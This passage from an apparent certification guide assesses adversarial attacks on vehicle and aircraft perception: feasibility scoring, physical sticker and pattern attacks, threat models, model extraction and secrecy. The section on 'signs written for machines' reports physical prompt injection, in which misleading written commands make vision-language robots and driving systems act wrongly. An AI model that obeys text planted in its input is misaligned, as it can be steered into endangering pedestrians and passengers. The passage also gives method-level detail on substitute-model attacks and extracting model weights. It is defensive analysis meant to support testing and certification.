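Under Breier and Hou's rule, one attack dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and requires no more time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity or equipment. The harder attack adds no risk while the easier one exists. The manufacturer should block the easier attack if it can, and then reassess the harder one. If it can't block the easier attack, it can set the harder one aside. No car maker can stop people from removing road signs, so by this reasoning the bag would permanently dominate the subtle pattern.

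The rule applies only if the damage is the same, which is less certain here. Human drivers notice a bag and report it, whereas a pattern that only cameras misread might stay up for weeks and affect every car with the same software. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker can benefit from deniability and from going unnoticed for longer, but they do not think an attack depends on this. An assessor who dismisses an adversarial example because an easier attack exists should therefore record what that attack is, how long it would last and how many vehicles it would affect.

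The easier attack also stays in the certification file, since one measure may stop both attacks. For example, checking signs against a map protects a car from both a bag over a sign and an adversarial pattern on it.

### Severity and the share of attacked inputs

Breier and Hou insist that assessors rate an attack's impact by its consequences, not by how clever the technique looks. A sophisticated attack on a display that only advises the driver still has a small impact.

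Severity also changes the balance between a defence's benefit and its cost in accuracy, which depends on the share a of all inputs that come from attackers. If a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by c and lowers it on attacked inputs by g, it reduces the total number of errors only if

a · g > (1 − a) · c, which means a > c / (c + g).

If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 2 percentage points and raises it on attacked inputs by 48, it raises overall accuracy once attackers supply more than 4% of inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of real image classifiers in which the threshold for one defence was 7.1%. A second defence was never the best choice, whatever share of inputs came from attackers.

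The formula counts all errors equally. By that measure, the defence would make a car worse unless attackers tampered with more than 7.1% of stop signs, or about one in fourteen, and nobody expects that. If an error under attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, or one input in 1,300.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of the paper's argument. He says security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. He thinks it is too optimistic in most cases to assume that an attacker is never present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

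### Turning the answers into a score

ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard for road vehicles, gives three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. Breier and Hou list the example values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
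| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

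Suppose someone wants a certain model of car to run a stop sign. The points below are illustrative, and another assessor might well choose others.

| Method | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Develop a pattern that hides the sign, without access to the car's software | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
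| Develop the pattern with a leaked copy of the software | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 18 | Medium |
| Reuse a pattern that someone has published for this car | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High |

The standard suggests giving a threat the same feasibility rating as the most feasible attack that could cause it. The bag alone therefore makes the threat highly feasible, and the manufacturer has to deal with missing signs whatever it thinks about patterns.

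The rating for the pattern depends heavily on a guess about how long the developer needed. If it was one month instead of six, the total would fall from 24 to 11 and the feasibility would rise from low to high. Publication has a similar effect because everyone else can copy the first attacker's research. Breier and Hou found that one attack on a car's electronics could receive any of the four ratings, depending on whether the attacker was the first to try it and how much access they had. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026), removing the need for inside knowledge cut the total by 13 points and raised the feasibility by two bands.

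Breier and Hou therefore recommend rating the attack as carried out by someone who copies a known method, unless there is evidence that each attacker would have to repeat the research. They also give no credit for secrecy unless the attacker needs information that is actually controlled. Both rules make sense for adversarial examples, although a software update might stop a published pattern from working. Breier and Hou cite earlier research that found no single number could express the effort needed to attack the machine-learning models in automated driving, so the file should show all five entries as well as the total.

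The other two methods in the standard are unsuitable here because they rate every attack that needs physical access as "very low", whatever the product. An assessor who counted a sticker on a road sign as physical access would rate the attack "very low" without examining the camera.

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research on vehicle cameras, applied the standard to published attacks. It rated all those using printed images, stickers or specially shaped objects as low or medium risk, often because the attacker needed full knowledge of the model, special equipment or expert skill. The five physical-world attacks it rated as high risk all used light, aimed at the camera or projected onto the scene, and none required knowledge of the target system. This is awkward for aviation, whose definition of an electronic attack probably excludes dazzling and projected light.

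### The dispute over movement

The first physical attacks used printed images. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed altered photographs and photographed the prints with a phone, and a classifier still misread the resulting pictures. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, doubted that such attacks mattered for cars, because a car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles.

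Lu and colleagues altered pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. At 0.5 m, a detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by one of the stronger methods. At 1.5 m, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. They thought that the fine pattern disappeared as the sign got smaller in the picture. They wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless someone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

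Their evidence was less clear than their title. The detector missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. One attack, which used patterns computed against a separate sign classifier, even became stronger with distance. At 0.5 m, the detector found 67% of unaltered signs and 47% of signs altered by this attack. At 1.5 m, it found 30% and 7%.

Other researchers soon made patterns that still worked when the object or camera moved. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused a classifier to mislabel it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

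Lu's group replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A classifier only has to label a picture of a sign, whereas a detector first has to find the sign in the scene. According to the short history in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. Two months after their reply, and within five months of first raising their doubts, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled two standard detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, including with physical objects, although they needed large changes. Movement does not prevent these attacks, but it seems to force the attacker to make larger, more visible changes.

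### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, in real driving conditions. However, one success does not show how vulnerable cars are in general.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from leading US brands. They recreated three published attacks that hide stop signs or speed limit signs, using two publicly available detectors in place of the cars' own software. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. They drove past each altered sign three times and checked whether the car displayed the right sign to the driver.

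Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, never worked. But the two successful combinations, both involving the stop sign and the same car, worked every time. One product can fail reliably even when the average across products is low, so a certifier needs the success rate for the specific product being certified.

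Wang and colleagues think that the cars' memory explains much of the gap. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and still did so a minute after the researchers had hidden it. They forgot it only after driving past the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To fake a sign, it has to work only once. If an attack has probability p of working at each of n independent moments, the chances are

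pⁿ for hiding a sign, and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for faking one.

If p is 50% and there are six moments, hiding succeeds 1.6% of the time and faking 98.4%. The measured difference was smaller because real moments are not independent. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory in tests on other models, one team's hiding attack succeeded 12.4% of the time and its faking attack 64.2%.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. The researchers drove at only 5 mph, on a sunny car park roof, and had to recreate the attacks from descriptions because the original code was not public. The results are good evidence that an attack's success against a research model is a poor guide to whether it will fool a particular car, but weaker evidence that memory protects a car.

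A later study that shares two of its authors supports the prediction about fake signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look to people like logos or graffiti but that a car's recognition system classifies as a traffic sign. The pictures succeeded 97% of the time against the systems of two leading car brands and, in a simulation, made a car brake needlessly in every run.

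Someone could get the same result by holding up a real stop sign beside a motorway, so Gilmer and colleagues' objection still partly applies. But a picture that passes for an advertisement could stay in place for weeks, and its purpose would be hard to prove. An assessor who relied only on the 6.67% figure would badly underestimate this kind of attack.

### Signs written for machines

Some newer robots and driving systems use vision-language models, which can read text in a scene and may treat it as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such systems with signs that carried misleading commands. In simulation, the attacks succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases for a drone that tracks objects, 81.8% for a driving system and 72.8% for a drone making an emergency landing. On a small real vehicle, the highest success rates were at least 87%.

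Writing on a sign takes no expertise, but plain signs did not always work. In one test, the driving system rightly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but it obeyed a sign with the same wording in different colours. The high success rates came from an automated search for effective wording and appearance, which required the attacker to query the model and know its general instructions.

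*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 written notes on robots that sort objects. The robots rarely went wrong unless their reasoning mentioned the note, but they often mentioned it without following it. Models differed in how often they detected the text and how often they followed it. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable cameras, found that injected text worked better when it suited the scene. In one scenario, the text was meant to make the model direct someone away from an exit.

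A readable sign is a large change to an image, so a test with tiny pixel changes would not cover it. The assessor should ask early on whether the system contains a model that interprets text. If it does, an attacker may need far less skill than they would have needed to attack the same product a few years ago.

### What recorded incidents show

Researchers staged all of these attacks on signs and cameras. Most recorded real attacks on machine learning use simpler tricks, such as those of the spammers and pirate streamers. In network security, where attackers try to evade detection every day, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues of no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used a model's gradients to get past an intrusion detector. Attackers rarely have access to the model, and simple changes that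 require no knowledge of it are more practical.

Airline crews have reported false satellite-navigation signals, particularly near conflict zones. These reports show that people do falsify the inputs that aircraft rely on, though some may be targeting drones or missiles and affecting airliners only because they are nearby. The reports do not show that anyone uses adversarial examples. A convincing forged signal deceives a receiver that is working as designed, whereas an adversarial example exploits an error that a model has learned. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026), which covers electric air taxis, lists both false satellite signals and printed patches that hide aircraft from cameras. The assessor needs separate evidence for each type of attack. If false signals could cause the same accident as an adversarial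 example, they may also be the easier method.

The basic methods for making adversarial examples have been public for years, so the lack of known attacks is some evidence that such attacks are rare. The evidence would be stronger if victims were likely to notice an attack. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports a survey in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common types of attack on machine learning. If an adversarial pattern makes a car miss a sign, the failure may look like an ordinary error, and the attacker can remove the pattern afterwards.

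The number of past attacks also depends on what attackers stood to gain. Fooling the camera usually achieves little while a driver or pilot is watching, but it achieves more once the system acts alone. A lack of attacks on the supervised version of a product is therefore weak evidence about its unsupervised successor. An assessor also cannot apply the 3/n rule for failure-free tests to years without an attack, because attackers decide when to act and may all start after the same publication.

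### How AI agents change the cost

AI agents can do some of the expert work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the description and code of published defences against adversarial examples and tested whether they could write programs to defeat those defences. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations. Another, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of a set of teaching exercises but only 13% of the real implementations.

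These figures date from March 2025. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so an assessor should not use 21% as an estimate of what they can do now.

In the scoring method, agents mainly reduce the points for time and expertise. In the hidden stop sign example, developing a pattern without access to the car's software scored 24. If an agent cut the work from six months to one and let a merely proficient person do it, the total would fall to 8 and the feasibility would rise from low to high, with no change to the car. This case is hypothetical because the agents in the benchmark had the defence's code, which an outsider attacking a commercial car would not have. They also worked only with digital images, and someone would still have to print the pattern, test it on a car and put it up.

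Agents reduce the points for opportunity much less. A runway behind a guarded fence would keep its ten points for difficult access however good agents became. The points for needing confidential knowledge also remain as long as the manufacturer keeps its model secret and an attacker can't succeed by using a substitute model or querying the product. An attack blocked by a fence will probably stay infeasible longer than one that is infeasible only because it needs an expert.

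The manufacturer has the code, the car and permission to test, so it can run the same agents before an attacker does. If the agents find a working pattern in a week, an estimate that finding one takes six months is no longer credible.

Breier and Hou would reopen a rating when someone publishes an attack on the same family of components, and they expect manufacturers to watch for such publications throughout the product's support period. For a vehicle's camera system, the manufacturer should also repeat the rating when a notably more capable AI agent becomes available, since vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade.

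## Writing the threat model and restricting access

Once an assessor accepts that someone might attack a product, the manufacturer has to write down which attacker the product must withstand. A useful threat model limits what the attacker can do and justifies each limit with a reason the assessor can check. A sentence such as "the system resists adversarial examples" does not help, because no test could confirm it.

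Suppose a town plans to run a driverless shuttle bus that recognises stop signs with a camera. Its threat model might look like this:

| Part | Entry | Reason to check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the shuttle drive past a stop sign | One of the signs protects a school crossing |
| Knowledge | The attacker has the public manual, but not the model's weights or training images | The manufacturer encrypts the weights and does not share the images |
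| Access | The attacker can reach the signs at night, but not the shuttle's interior or network | The signs stand on a public street, and the depot has a guard |
| Permitted changes | Stickers on up to a tenth of the sign, with the lettering still readable | People would report a sign they could not read |
| Attempts | 50 passes of the shuttle | The shuttle passes 50 times a day, and staff remove stickers every morning |
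| Adaptation | The attacker knows that the shuttle has a detector for suspicious stickers | The manufacturer advertises it |

### Goal and knowledge

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attackers' goals into integrity violations, availability breakdowns and privacy compromises. An integrity violation makes the system produce wrong outputs, as in the shuttle example. An availability breakdown keeps people from using the system when they need it.

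If the attacker wanted to block traffic instead, the requirement would change. A detector that halts the shuttle at every suspicious sticker might protect the school crossing, but it would also let anyone with a sticker stop the shuttle, so the assessor would have to count needless stops as failures. Response times would matter too, since some attacks only slow a model down.

A privacy compromise reveals something about the model or its training data. This can matter for road safety because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, copying a model is often a step towards other attacks.

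The taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they know, with a gray-box attacker between the white-box attacker and the black-box attacker, who knows little or nothing. A gray-box attacker might know the model's architecture but not its weights, or have data similar to the training data. The shuttle's attacker is close to black-box, so testers would get a shuttle and its manual and would have to build a substitute model themselves. If the entry were "white-box", the manufacturer would have to hand over the weights, and the testers could compute harmful stickers directly.

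A system that withstands a good white-box test will usually withstand less informed attackers too. The exception is a defence that hides the model's gradients without removing its errors. A white-box search can then miss harmful inputs, so testers should also try a transfer attack.

### Access

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities, including submitting queries, changing source code and controlling part of the training data. One capability, "testing data control", covers both putting a sticker on a sign and rewriting the camera's pixels. A certifier has to separate these two because they require different evidence.

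*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes published attacks on surroundings, sensors and training data. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), a security study of the models built into Apple devices, gives an example of tampering with the model itself.

| What the attacker can reach | Example | Evidence to ask for |
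|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | A printed patch beside the road made a vehicle steer towards it | Trials with real or simulated objects at the distances, angles and light levels of the approved conditions |
| Sensor | A laser in one vehicle misled the lidar, or laser scanner, of another | Tests with the same kind of interference |
| Camera stream | Malicious software alters pixels on their way to the model | Proof that the computer rejects altered frames, and a search for harmful pixel changes if someone could get past that check |
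| Training data | Someone plants images that teach the model to turn right when it sees a certain pattern on a billboard | Records of where each image came from, and a search for hidden triggers |
| Model | Changing 16 bytes of one model's weights altered its answer on seven of eight test inputs | Checks that the weights are unchanged, at start-up and in use |

Testers of the shuttle should try ordinary objects as well as strange-looking patterns, because a person at the roadside could also use a bin or a parked bicycle to mislead it. *Natural Adversaries* (2024), a study of realistic roadside objects, reports that earlier attacks on driving systems mostly relied on full knowledge of the model and conspicuous patterns.

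Agyemang and colleagues also offer a good example of this part. They distinguish between an ordinary app, an attacker who controls the device, and a remote attacker who can only send content such as text messages. They consider the remote attacker the weakest, but also the most important for features such as spam filters. They list the threats they exclude, such as tampering with Apple's own updates, so readers can see which ones someone else has to deal with.

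### Permitted changes

Researchers like norm balls because describing every permitted change with a single number, ε, makes the mathematics easy. But a norm ball does not specify an attacker's goal, means of access or number of attempts, and it often does not match the changes a person could make.

Suppose a white sticker on a dark sign covers 20 × 20 pixels of a 224 × 224 colour image and changes each of the 1,200 values there from 0 to 1. In the L-infinity norm this change has size 1, so any ball around the original image that is large enough to include it also includes every other possible image. In the L2 norm its size is √1,200, or about 34.6. A ball of that radius also includes images in which all 150,528 values have changed by 0.089, or about 23 steps on a 256-step scale, which nobody could do with a sticker. A manufacturer that proves robustness only in a smaller ball has no evidence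 about the sticker, but it will almost certainly fail to prove robustness in a ball large enough to include it.

It is better to start from the sticker. Let A(x) be the set of all images the camera could record of scene x once the attacker has added the permitted stickers. The assessor then wants to know

Risk_A(f) = P{(x, y) : f gives a wrong output for at least one x′ in A(x)},

the probability that an ordinary scene is one in which the attacker could succeed. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, use this kind of definition for support vector regression, an older method of predicting numbers. They write that the shape of the set is "dictated by the problem at hand", and they let users test several sets.

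They also allow the changes used in training to differ from those used to assess the risk. A certifier could do the same, letting the manufacturer train the model however it likes but basing the test on the threat model. Their mathematical bounds do not cover deep networks, so the shuttle's risk would have to be estimated from trials and simulation.

A norm ball does describe what some attackers can do. Suppose someone can alter the shuttle's camera stream while a remote operator watches the same pictures. The changes must then be too faint for the operator to notice, so the manufacturer can choose ε by testing what operators notice. If nobody is watching, the attacker can replace the whole picture, and there is no reason to limit ε.

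### Attempts and adaptation

A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous. If a sticker works on 2% of passes and the passes are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 50 passes is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

To keep the daily chance below 1%, the sticker would have to work on fewer than about one pass in 5,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 15,000 passes with that one sticker and no failures. If staff removed stickers weekly, the attacker would have 350 passes and the requirement would be about seven times stricter.

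The number of queries an attacker can make to learn about the model needs a separate limit. Someone who has the device can feed it images directly, and at 30 images a second, 1,000 queries take about half a minute. A limit on queries is therefore credible only if the attacker can't buy, rent or steal the device.

An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long history of defences that looked effective only because their inventors had tested them against weak attackers. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each, and Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

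*AD²* (2026) presents a detector for false signals injected into driving cameras, and reports promising results in simulation. The tests assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. The researchers argue that adapting an attack to evade it would be difficult because the attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns. They may be right, but a manufacturer who wanted to rely on this argument would have to let testers who know how the detector works try to evade it.

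### Valentin's plan for restricting access

Valentin would have the manufacturer prevent attacks by restricting access, and does not require the model itself to be defended even when there is an attacker. His table lists the measures for three kinds of attack and two routes.

Valentin proposes that the manufacturer defend against white-box attacks by hiding the model's parameters and architecture, whether the attacker would modify the sensor or objects in the world. If a less informed attacker would modify the sensor, the manufacturer restricts access to the sensor. If an attacker without access to the model would modify objects in the world, the manufacturer restricts access to the training data, which makes it harder to build a good substitute model. Valentin proposes no measure against an attacker who can query the model and modify objects in the world, and enters only "feasible" for this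 case.

In his conclusions, he asks for enough "model obfuscation" that an attacker cannot learn the details of the parameters. He says the manufacturer may also need to restrict the data and must prevent physical access to the sensor and computer. He would leave formal guarantees out of certification for now, because he considers them conceptually incomplete and they often require too much computation. He would treat defences such as adversarial training as optional improvements.

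Protecting the sensor and computer is sound advice, because someone who can open the device can replace its parts or code, and no property of the model would help. But Valentin assumes an attacker who has access to the device and can query it without limit, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that nobody may reach it. The rule can work for an airliner in a guarded hangar, but not for a private car, whose owner has the camera, the computer and unlimited queries. The owner can also put a sticker on a sign, the attack that Valentin calls feasible but offers no remedy for.

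### Copying a model through its answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how little an attacker needs to know. They assumed that the attacker sees only the label the target gives to each input, and has neither the model nor its training data. Their attack on an image classifier works as follows:

1. Collect a few typical images, for example ten of each handwritten digit, and ask the target to label them.
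2. Train a substitute model on these images and labels.
3. For each image x, make a new one, x + λ · sign(J), where J lists how strongly each pixel affects the substitute's score for the target's label and λ is the step size.
4. Ask the target to label the new images, add them to the collection and train the substitute again.
5. After several rounds, run a white-box attack on the substitute and present the results to the target.

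Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The third step matters because it concentrates the queries where the output is changing. When the team queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute learned nothing useful.

A model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a related paper, reports that only 800 inputs were labelled for those two attacks. These models were simple by today's standards. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that customers train the Google service on their own data, unlike Google's ready-made vision service.

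Hiding the weights did not stop this attack. Hiding the training data did not stop it either, because the starting images did not have to come from the target's training distribution. Limiting the queries might have stopped it. The shuttle's attacker sees at most whether it stops, 50 times a day, so 800 queries would take 16 days and 6,400 would take more than four months, and someone would have to change the sign between passes. Valentin's plan is much stronger for this shuttle than for a car on general sale.

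Some evidence also supports restricting access to the training data. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) found that most published transfer attacks used substitutes whose training data overlapped with the target's, so the reported success rates overstate what an attacker without such data could do. But anyone can photograph road signs, and many manufacturers start from a publicly available model. An assessor should ask which public models and data sets were used in the product before giving credit for keeping training images secret.

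Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding by Demontis and colleagues that the success of a transfer attack depends on how complex the substitute model is and how vulnerable the target model is. Because the attacker chooses the substitute, the manufacturer can only change the target. This is an argument for requiring some defence of the target model.

### Taking the model out of the device

A model inside a product is often easy to copy. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. An automated tool called DeMistify reused the models of 1,250 of 1,511 top apps (82.73%). *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models, and that researchers could extract 66% of the protected ones. Together, these figures mean about 80% of the apps'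 models could be extracted.

Agyemang and colleagues found readable parameters in 368 of the 1,137 model files they collected from Apple systems. Many files were identical across phones, tablets and televisions, so an attack developed on one product could work on the others. A car maker that uses the same network in several vehicles has the same problem.

Phone apps do not have to pass a safety certification, and a vehicle's computer may be better protected. Tesla encrypts the weights of its driving system and decrypts them only in secure memory. *Glitching AP4*, a conference talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes how they got into this computer. After removing components from the circuit board, they briefly lowered a chip's supply voltage at start-up, so that it skipped the check that its software came from Tesla. This worked 292 times in 60,083 attempts, or about once every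 six seconds at 33 attempts a second, though they measured the rate on only one chip. They could then extract the key that protects the weights, although the chip's deepest keys seemed to be safe.

Other methods are much harder. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues studied whether an attacker could work out a model's weights from the device's power consumption in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026). In simulations without measurement noise, recovering a key of AES, a standard cipher, took fewer than ten recordings. Making a working copy of an eight-layer network took 5,000 recordings, and an 11-layer network took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million.

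Recovering a full network's exact weights under realistic conditions therefore remains unsolved, but few attackers need exact weights. Qaiss and colleagues note that an approximate copy can be enough to make adversarial examples and takes far fewer recordings. When a manufacturer writes that nobody can extract its model, the assessor should ask whether this includes approximate copies.

### Secrecy as one layer

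In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything but the key. The key can be the only secret because its owner can replace it if it is stolen. Security engineers have applied this principle far beyond ciphers, and it counts against a plan that begins with hiding the model.

Kerckhoffs's principle fits neural networks badly, though, because they have no small key that the owner can change. Every unit has the same weights, and after a leak the manufacturer would have to retrain the model and probably have it approved again. Relying on secrecy is therefore more dangerous than it is for a cipher. But a certifier who applied the principle strictly would require a model that is safe against a fully informed attacker, which may be more than any manufacturer can deliver for a large vision system.

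Secrecy does make attacks harder. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that advanced extraction methods that work in the laboratory often fail on real applications. Wang and colleagues also measured a low success rate on commercial cars, using attacks built without the cars' own software. Vassilev and colleagues are more cautious about query limits and similar measures against copying, because a motivated attacker with enough resources can get around them.

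The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats such controls as a foundation. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* reports the NCSC's position that weaknesses specific to machine learning often need dedicated measures too, though these are not yet mature. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* advises applying defences in proportion to the risk of the application. Encrypted weights might be enough for a display that only advises a driver, but a shuttle at a school crossing would need more.

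An assessor can find out how much a product depends on secrecy by attacking it with and without the hidden information. Suppose a sticker computed from the real weights works on 90% of passes, and one computed from a substitute model works on 5%. The low figure holds only as long as the weights stay secret. The manufacturer then has to explain what protects them, how it would notice a leak, and what it would do immediately afterwards. If both figures are low, a leak matters much less.

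### What secrecy costs outside assessors

The measures that keep attackers out also keep out researchers and accident investigators. Members of the same team had previously broken into an earlier version of Tesla's computer. According to the description of the team's Chaos Computer Club talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat*, protecting the code and models also makes it harder for outsiders to reach camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain crashes. Kühnapfel and colleagues say one benefit of their attack is that independent researchers can search for weaknesses, including adversarial examples, but warn that the opportunity for such analysis is closing.

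Lack of access has already weakened the public evidence. Feldman and colleagues, for example, could not test Tesla's own detector in their study of emergency lights.

A manufacturer can give the certifier access to its model while keeping it from attackers. Testers could work with the weights on the manufacturer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The manufacturer could encrypt camera recordings with a separate key, so that investigators can read them without gaining access to the model. Each additional person with access makes a leak slightly more likely, but this risk seems acceptable. If the manufacturer refuses a white-box test, citing secrecy, nobody outside the company can judge how much the secrecy helps.

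### Common errors

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A norm ball takes the place of the attacker | The file gives a value for ε but no person, place or tool |
| The value of ε comes from a research benchmark | Nobody can connect it with what an attacker could do or would need to hide |
| The attacker has less access than a customer | The file rules out queries, although anyone can buy the product |
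| The attacker does not adapt | Testers used only standard attacks, or switched off the detector during the search |
| Secrecy counts twice | The hidden model lowers the feasibility rating and is also the reason for skipping a white-box test |
| The number of attempts is missing | The results give a success rate per attempt, but not per day or for the whole fleet |
| Only wrong outputs count as failures | Nobody recorded needless stops or slow responses |
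| Exclusions have no owner | The file calls a threat "out of scope" without naming who deals with it |

A threat model can also make the attacker too strong. Testers might train their substitute on the manufacturer's own images, or assume that a person at the roadside can control every pixel. A sign of this error is that nobody can describe how a real person would carry out the successful attack. The error does harm if the manufacturer responds with a defence that makes the shuttle worse at reading ordinary signs.

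## What to require when no attacker is assumed

If the security assessment finds no realistic attacker, the manufacturer still has to show how often glare, dirt, vibration and compression cause a failure. A certifier should ask for tests throughout a stated operational design domain, tests with realistic disturbances, an upper bound on the failure probability, a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and monitoring in service.

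### A domain with a risk budget

For an emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians with a camera, "daylight, including rain" is too vague a domain to test. The manufacturer should list the factors that change the image, such as the height of the sun, rain, road surface, distance, clothing and dirt on the lens, and divide each into levels. Six factors with four levels each give 4,096 combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of levels from different factors. These tests would expose a failure that occurs when the sun is low and the road is wet, but could miss one that occurs only when the lens is also dirty.

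Covering the conditions does not show how much each one contributes to the risk. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a risk budget, in which each condition counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

P_total ≈ ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + … + ω_kP_k ≤ p.

Here P₁ is the failure probability in the first condition, ω₁ is that condition's share of use, and p is the highest acceptable total. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set p before testing begins, because engineers cannot work out from the model how much risk society should accept.

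Suppose the authority allows the braking system to miss one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters, and the manufacturer submits these illustrative figures:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Probability of a miss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rain | 8% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Low sun | 2% | 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total miss rate is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, well within the limit of 10⁻⁵. But if the sun were low in 20% of encounters and the sky clear in 72%, the same system's miss rate would be about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the limit. The approval should therefore state the share of encounters assumed for each condition.

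The sum can leave out failures that need two conditions at once. Levy and Perl's braking example has separate terms for glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. The combination of glare and scratches needs its own row, because a scratched lens scatters sunlight and the two together may hide a pedestrian whom the camera would have detected with either one alone.

### Choosing realistic disturbances

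In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) test a model against the errors expected in its application. Someone who knows the sensor describes its likely errors, which may vary with the input. For example, a thermometer may be less accurate at high temperatures. A program then randomly generates many copies of an input with such errors and counts how often the model's answer changes. One of their examples is a model that predicts fog at Graz airport from ten weather variables, for which reliable information about the errors exists.

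They consider this method unsuitable for inputs with many dimensions, such as images, because it would need too many samples. That seems too pessimistic, because the number of samples needed to estimate a probability depends on how small the probability is, not on the number of pixels. For a camera, the harder task is to describe the disturbances correctly.

The result depends heavily on how the noise is described, so a manufacturer could improve its result by choosing a convenient noise model. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models under random noise. One ordinary network kept its correct answer on CIFAR-10 images 47% of the time under uniform noise with a radius of 0.12, but only 31% of the time under Gaussian noise at the same nominal radius and 30% under Laplace noise, which has more extreme values.

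None of the three resembles a scratch, which affects neighbouring pixels together and stays in place from frame to frame. The certifier should ask for recordings that support each simulated disturbance. For rain, these could be pictures taken by the actual camera through a wet windscreen, and the simulated rain could be adjusted until it causes similar errors.

### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

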